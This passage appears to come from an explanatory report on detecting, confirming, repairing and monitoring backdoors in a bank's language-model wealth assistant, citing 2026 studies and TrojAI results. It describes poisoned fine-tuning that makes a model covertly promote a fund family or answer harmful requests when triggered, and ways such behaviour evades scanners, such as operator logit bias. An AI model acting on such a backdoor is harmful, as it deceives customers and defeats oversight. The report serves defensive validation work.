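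*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes two tools that failed on the same trigger. Both read a language model's activations and detected a simple trigger well, with a ROC-AUC above 0.94, but did little better than chance on a more complex trigger that depended on context. The paper's own method, which uses different evidence, was nearly perfect on the complex trigger. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different problem. Most methods that read a model's internal numbers agreed closely with one another, as did those that used only its outputs, and combining different kinds of method added information.

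For the tools a bank might use on the wealth assistant, a reasonable guess would be:

| Pair of tools | Evidence | What the second tool adds |
|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison and adapter statistics | Both use the changes in the weights | Little |
| Microsoft's scanner and BAIT | Both depend on text that the model has learned by heart | Little for promotion in varied wording |
| Weight comparison and output comparison | Weights, and token probabilities on ordinary text | More, since each found altered models that the other missed |
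| Paired test and a count of company names in the training data | Answers, and the dialogues behind them | A lot, if the poisoned dialogues name the company |

A second tool that uses different evidence helps only if it is accurate enough. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compared several kinds of detector on four models without first training the detectors on each backdoor. The best single feature from a sparse autoencoder reached a ROC-AUC of 0.78 to 0.87, and detectors based on weights were less reliable. If scores follow a bell curve, a tool with a ROC-AUC of 0.8 catches only about 19% of bad cases at a 2% false-alarm rate. A flag from that tool multiplies the odds that a model is bad by about 10, and a pass lowers them only slightly.

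The largest measured trial of combined detectors comes from the TrojAI competition. Reese and colleagues fitted a formula to combine the scores that submitted detectors had given each model. They measured the results by cross-entropy loss, which penalizes confident mistakes. Lower is better, and a detector that always outputs 50% scores 0.693.

In Round 3, on models held back from the contestants, a combination of 17 detectors scored 0.171, compared with 0.293 for the best single detector. In Round 5, which used models that sort reviews into positive and negative, the best combination scored 0.152, compared with 0.241 for the best single detector. But in Round 2, the best single detector scored 0.383, better than both combinations, which scored 0.414 and 0.716. The combination that scored 0.716 did worse than always answering "50%".

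Reese and colleagues explain the gains with Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that the majority of a large group is almost sure to be right if each voter is right slightly more than half the time. The basic theorem assumes that the voters judge independently. Three independent tools that are each right 80% of the time give a correct majority about 90% of the time, but three copies of one tool are right only 80% of the time. Many of the TrojAI entries were successive versions from the same team, so they may not have been independent. The trial also covered only image models and fairly small text models. A bank would need its own known-bad models to fit such a formula.

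### What a pass does not cover

A pass applies to one set of weights, tested in one set-up. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) makes the related point that a deployed system's answers depend on the model, the rule for choosing tokens, the documents the system retrieves and the way the firm runs it.

A scan of a model's weights can't detect promotion added by the separate software that picks each token from the model's probabilities. Many such programs let operators add a fixed amount to the logit of a token of their choice. Adding 2 multiplies that token's odds by e², or about 7.4, so a fund family's name with a 10% chance of coming next would have a 45% chance. The weights and their checksum would not change, so the bank can find this only by testing answers from the complete system that customers use.

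The same is true of new standing instructions or factsheets. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds memory and plugins to the parts an examiner has to inspect.

Hidden behaviour can also stay dormant until the bank fine-tunes the model again, so a pass on the supplier's version does not apply to a version that the bank has trained further. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for some kinds of neural network, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find, even with all the weights.

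A contractor who only supplies dialogues has less power than someone who controls the whole training process. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studies backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can teach the model that rule, an examiner can learn it too, from no more labelled examples than the attacker used. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. But the examiner needs prompts already sorted by whether they set off the backdoor, and a bank with a suspect model doesn't have them. Kaneko's result is also about working out the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

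### When to test again

The checks that the bank should repeat depend on what has changed.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights or a new adapter from the supplier | All checks |
| Further fine-tuning by the bank | All checks, with the approved version as an extra reference |
| New standing instructions | Paired test and guardrail test |
| New documents or retrieval source | The same tests, with and without the documents |
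| New software or settings for choosing tokens | The same tests, on the complete system |
| A better scanner or a newly reported attack | A scan of the stored files |

The bank's own fine-tuning belongs in the table because even clean data can weaken a model's refusals. Li and colleagues also found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks at another stage.

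*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh set. The fixed set makes versions comparable, and the fresh one covers questions that the supplier hasn't had a chance to prepare for. A simple measure of change between version t and the next one is

D = share of requests x for which g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)

where g is the type of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the customer to a person. If 12 of 400 requests have a different outcome, D is 3%, and a reviewer reads those 12. *RADE* warns that D misses a change in the content of an answer when its type stays the same. An update that answers every retirement question as before, but now recommends the favoured family, would have a D of zero. The bank can deal with this by recording the first company named as part of the outcome.

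*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) adds a way to decide when a change is too large. The firm writes down in advance what would be unacceptable for each use, sorts its test questions by type of risk, runs each question several times and sets a limit for each type. Separate limits matter for the wealth assistant, because an improvement on mortgage questions could otherwise hide a new bias on pensions.

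The supplier may not announce every change. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, cites earlier work in which ChatGPT's accuracy and style changed while its version label stayed the same. If the supplier hosts the assistant, the bank should repeat the fixed set on a schedule, perhaps weekly, as well as after announced updates.

### Confirming a flag

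The bank should try to reproduce the behaviour with questions that the scanner didn't use. If the scanner produced a candidate trigger, validators can add it to 100 new questions and compare its effect with that of harmless phrases of similar length. They can run the same test on the base model and an honest fine-tune as controls.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows what the results might look like. The test used 21 opening phrases: the real trigger, to check that the test worked, and 20 others, including imitation triggers, appeals to authority and rare phrases. No phrase set off the bad behaviour more than 2% of the time on a clean adapter or on one trained on 5 poisoned examples, too few to plant a working backdoor. With 15 and 20 examples, the most effective phrase worked 28% and 53% of the time, respectively, while the average over all the phrases stayed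 below 10%. With 25 and 50, the most effective phrase always worked, and the average rose to about 30% because several other phrases also began to work.

The bank doesn't know the real trigger, but it can check its test on one of its own known-bad models. If one phrase has an unusually large effect on the suspect model and none on the honest fine-tune, a planted backdoor is a likely explanation. If many unrelated phrases have an effect, the cause could be a weak guardrail or a backdoor that has spread to similar wording.

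A reproducible effect may still be accidental. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop weaknesses on their own when they learn false shortcuts from their training data, and that attackers may be able to exploit these weaknesses as they would planted triggers. As with a lost guardrail, the bank can act on the defect without knowing its cause.

### Rejecting, retraining or repairing the model

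Rejecting the assistant is the safest choice if another supplier can provide a replacement. The bank should keep the files and test results, since it may need them in a dispute, and check whether the same contractor worked on any of its other models.

If the bank wants to keep the product, the supplier can fine-tune a trusted copy of the base model without any of the contractor's dialogues. Removing only the 50 dialogues that name the fund family would be risky, since others may carry the preference without naming it. Retraining produces a new model, which has to go through every check again.

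Repair means changing the poisoned model itself. The obvious method is to train it on examples of good behaviour, but this often leaves much of the backdoor in place. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) instead added a second backdoor with a trigger they had chosen, then trained the model to refuse harmful requests containing that trigger. They had found that different backdoors with the same purpose change a model's activations in similar ways, so they expected that removing their own would weaken the unknown one.

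The test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with backdoors that made it answer harmful requests. Each percentage is the share of 99 such requests that the model did not refuse when the attacker's trigger was present.

| Attacker's trigger | Before repair | After training on refusals | After the dummy-backdoor repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 1.01% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 7.07% |
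| A sentence structure | 77.78% | 24.24% | 2.02% |

GPT-4o scored the model's general helpfulness from 0 to 10. The score rose slightly in all three cases, from 5.30 to 5.44 for the random string, but fell on a Mistral model, for instance from 4.63 to 4.04. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers identified refusals by keyword, which can misjudge individual answers. They didn't test an attacker who knew about the defence.

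The defender also has to know what the hidden behaviour is. When the researchers planted a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users, removing it barely affected the backdoor that made the model answer harmful requests. For the wealth assistant, the dummy backdoor would presumably have to make the model promote a fund family, and nobody has tested whether that works.

Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because some weakness may remain after any repair. The bank should not rely on the scanner that first flagged the model to approve the repaired version, because the repair may have removed the sign it detects but left some of the promotion. A paired test on new retirement questions would be better evidence.

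### Monitoring live answers

Xie treats monitoring as statistical process control, the method factories use to notice when a machine has drifted out of adjustment. The firm chooses a score for each conversation, measures its normal level and raises an alarm when the score departs from that level for long enough. The firm could score whether the wealth assistant names a given company and whether it refuses to answer. It should measure the normal level on the reference model in the paired test, because the assistant's own baseline would already include the promotion.

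A cumulative sum is a common way to set the alarm. Suppose that the reference model names the fund family in 5% of retirement answers and the bank wants to notice a rise to 10%. After each retirement answer, a program updates a running total W:

W_new = max(0, W_old + s)

If the answer mentions the family, s is ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.69. If it doesn't, s is ln(0.90/0.95), or −0.054. The total stays near zero while mentions are at the normal rate and climbs when they become too frequent. With the alarm set at 5, the program would detect a rise to 10% after roughly 200 retirement answers. If the assistant mentioned the family every time, the program would detect it after eight answers. It would give a false alarm about once in 11,000 answers.

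To watch 200 companies while keeping the overall false-alarm rate the same, the bank would have to raise the alarm threshold from 5 to 10.3, assuming each company has the same normal rate. The program would then need about 460 answers to detect the rise to 10%, which would take nearly five days at a bank that gets 100 retirement questions a day.

*The Dice Roll Method* uses another measure, the population stability index, which many banks already apply to credit scorecards. If company i had a share eᵢ of mentions in the normal period and aᵢ now, the index is

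PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change. If one family's share goes from 5% to 15%, and the others shrink in proportion, the index is 0.12. If it goes from 5% to 8%, the index is 0.015, so slight promotion would go unnoticed. The index is a useful summary, but the bank should also keep a running total for each company.

Counts from real customers can change even when the assistant hasn't. News about a fund family may lead more people to ask about it, and a tax deadline brings more retirement questions. A program can separate these effects from a change in the assistant by also asking the same questions every day. These daily test questions are even more useful for tracking refusals, because few real customers ask for help with money laundering. The bank should also watch for a rise in refusals of ordinary questions.

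Some scores need a person to judge the answer, which is slow and expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human judgements with those of another language model. In one simulated test, the deployed model received harder questions from step 200, and its error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for the comparison method, and kept false alarms below the 15% target. Both alarms came more than 200 steps after the error rate passed the limit, so a bank would also need to correct the advice given in the meantime.

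Rates won't reveal a backdoor that somebody triggers once a month. To find one, the bank must be able to investigate a single complaint, which requires complete logs stored where neither the supplier nor the assistant can alter them. When an alarm goes off, the bank can switch off retirement advice, send those customers to human advisers and leave the rest of the assistant running while validators repeat the paired test.
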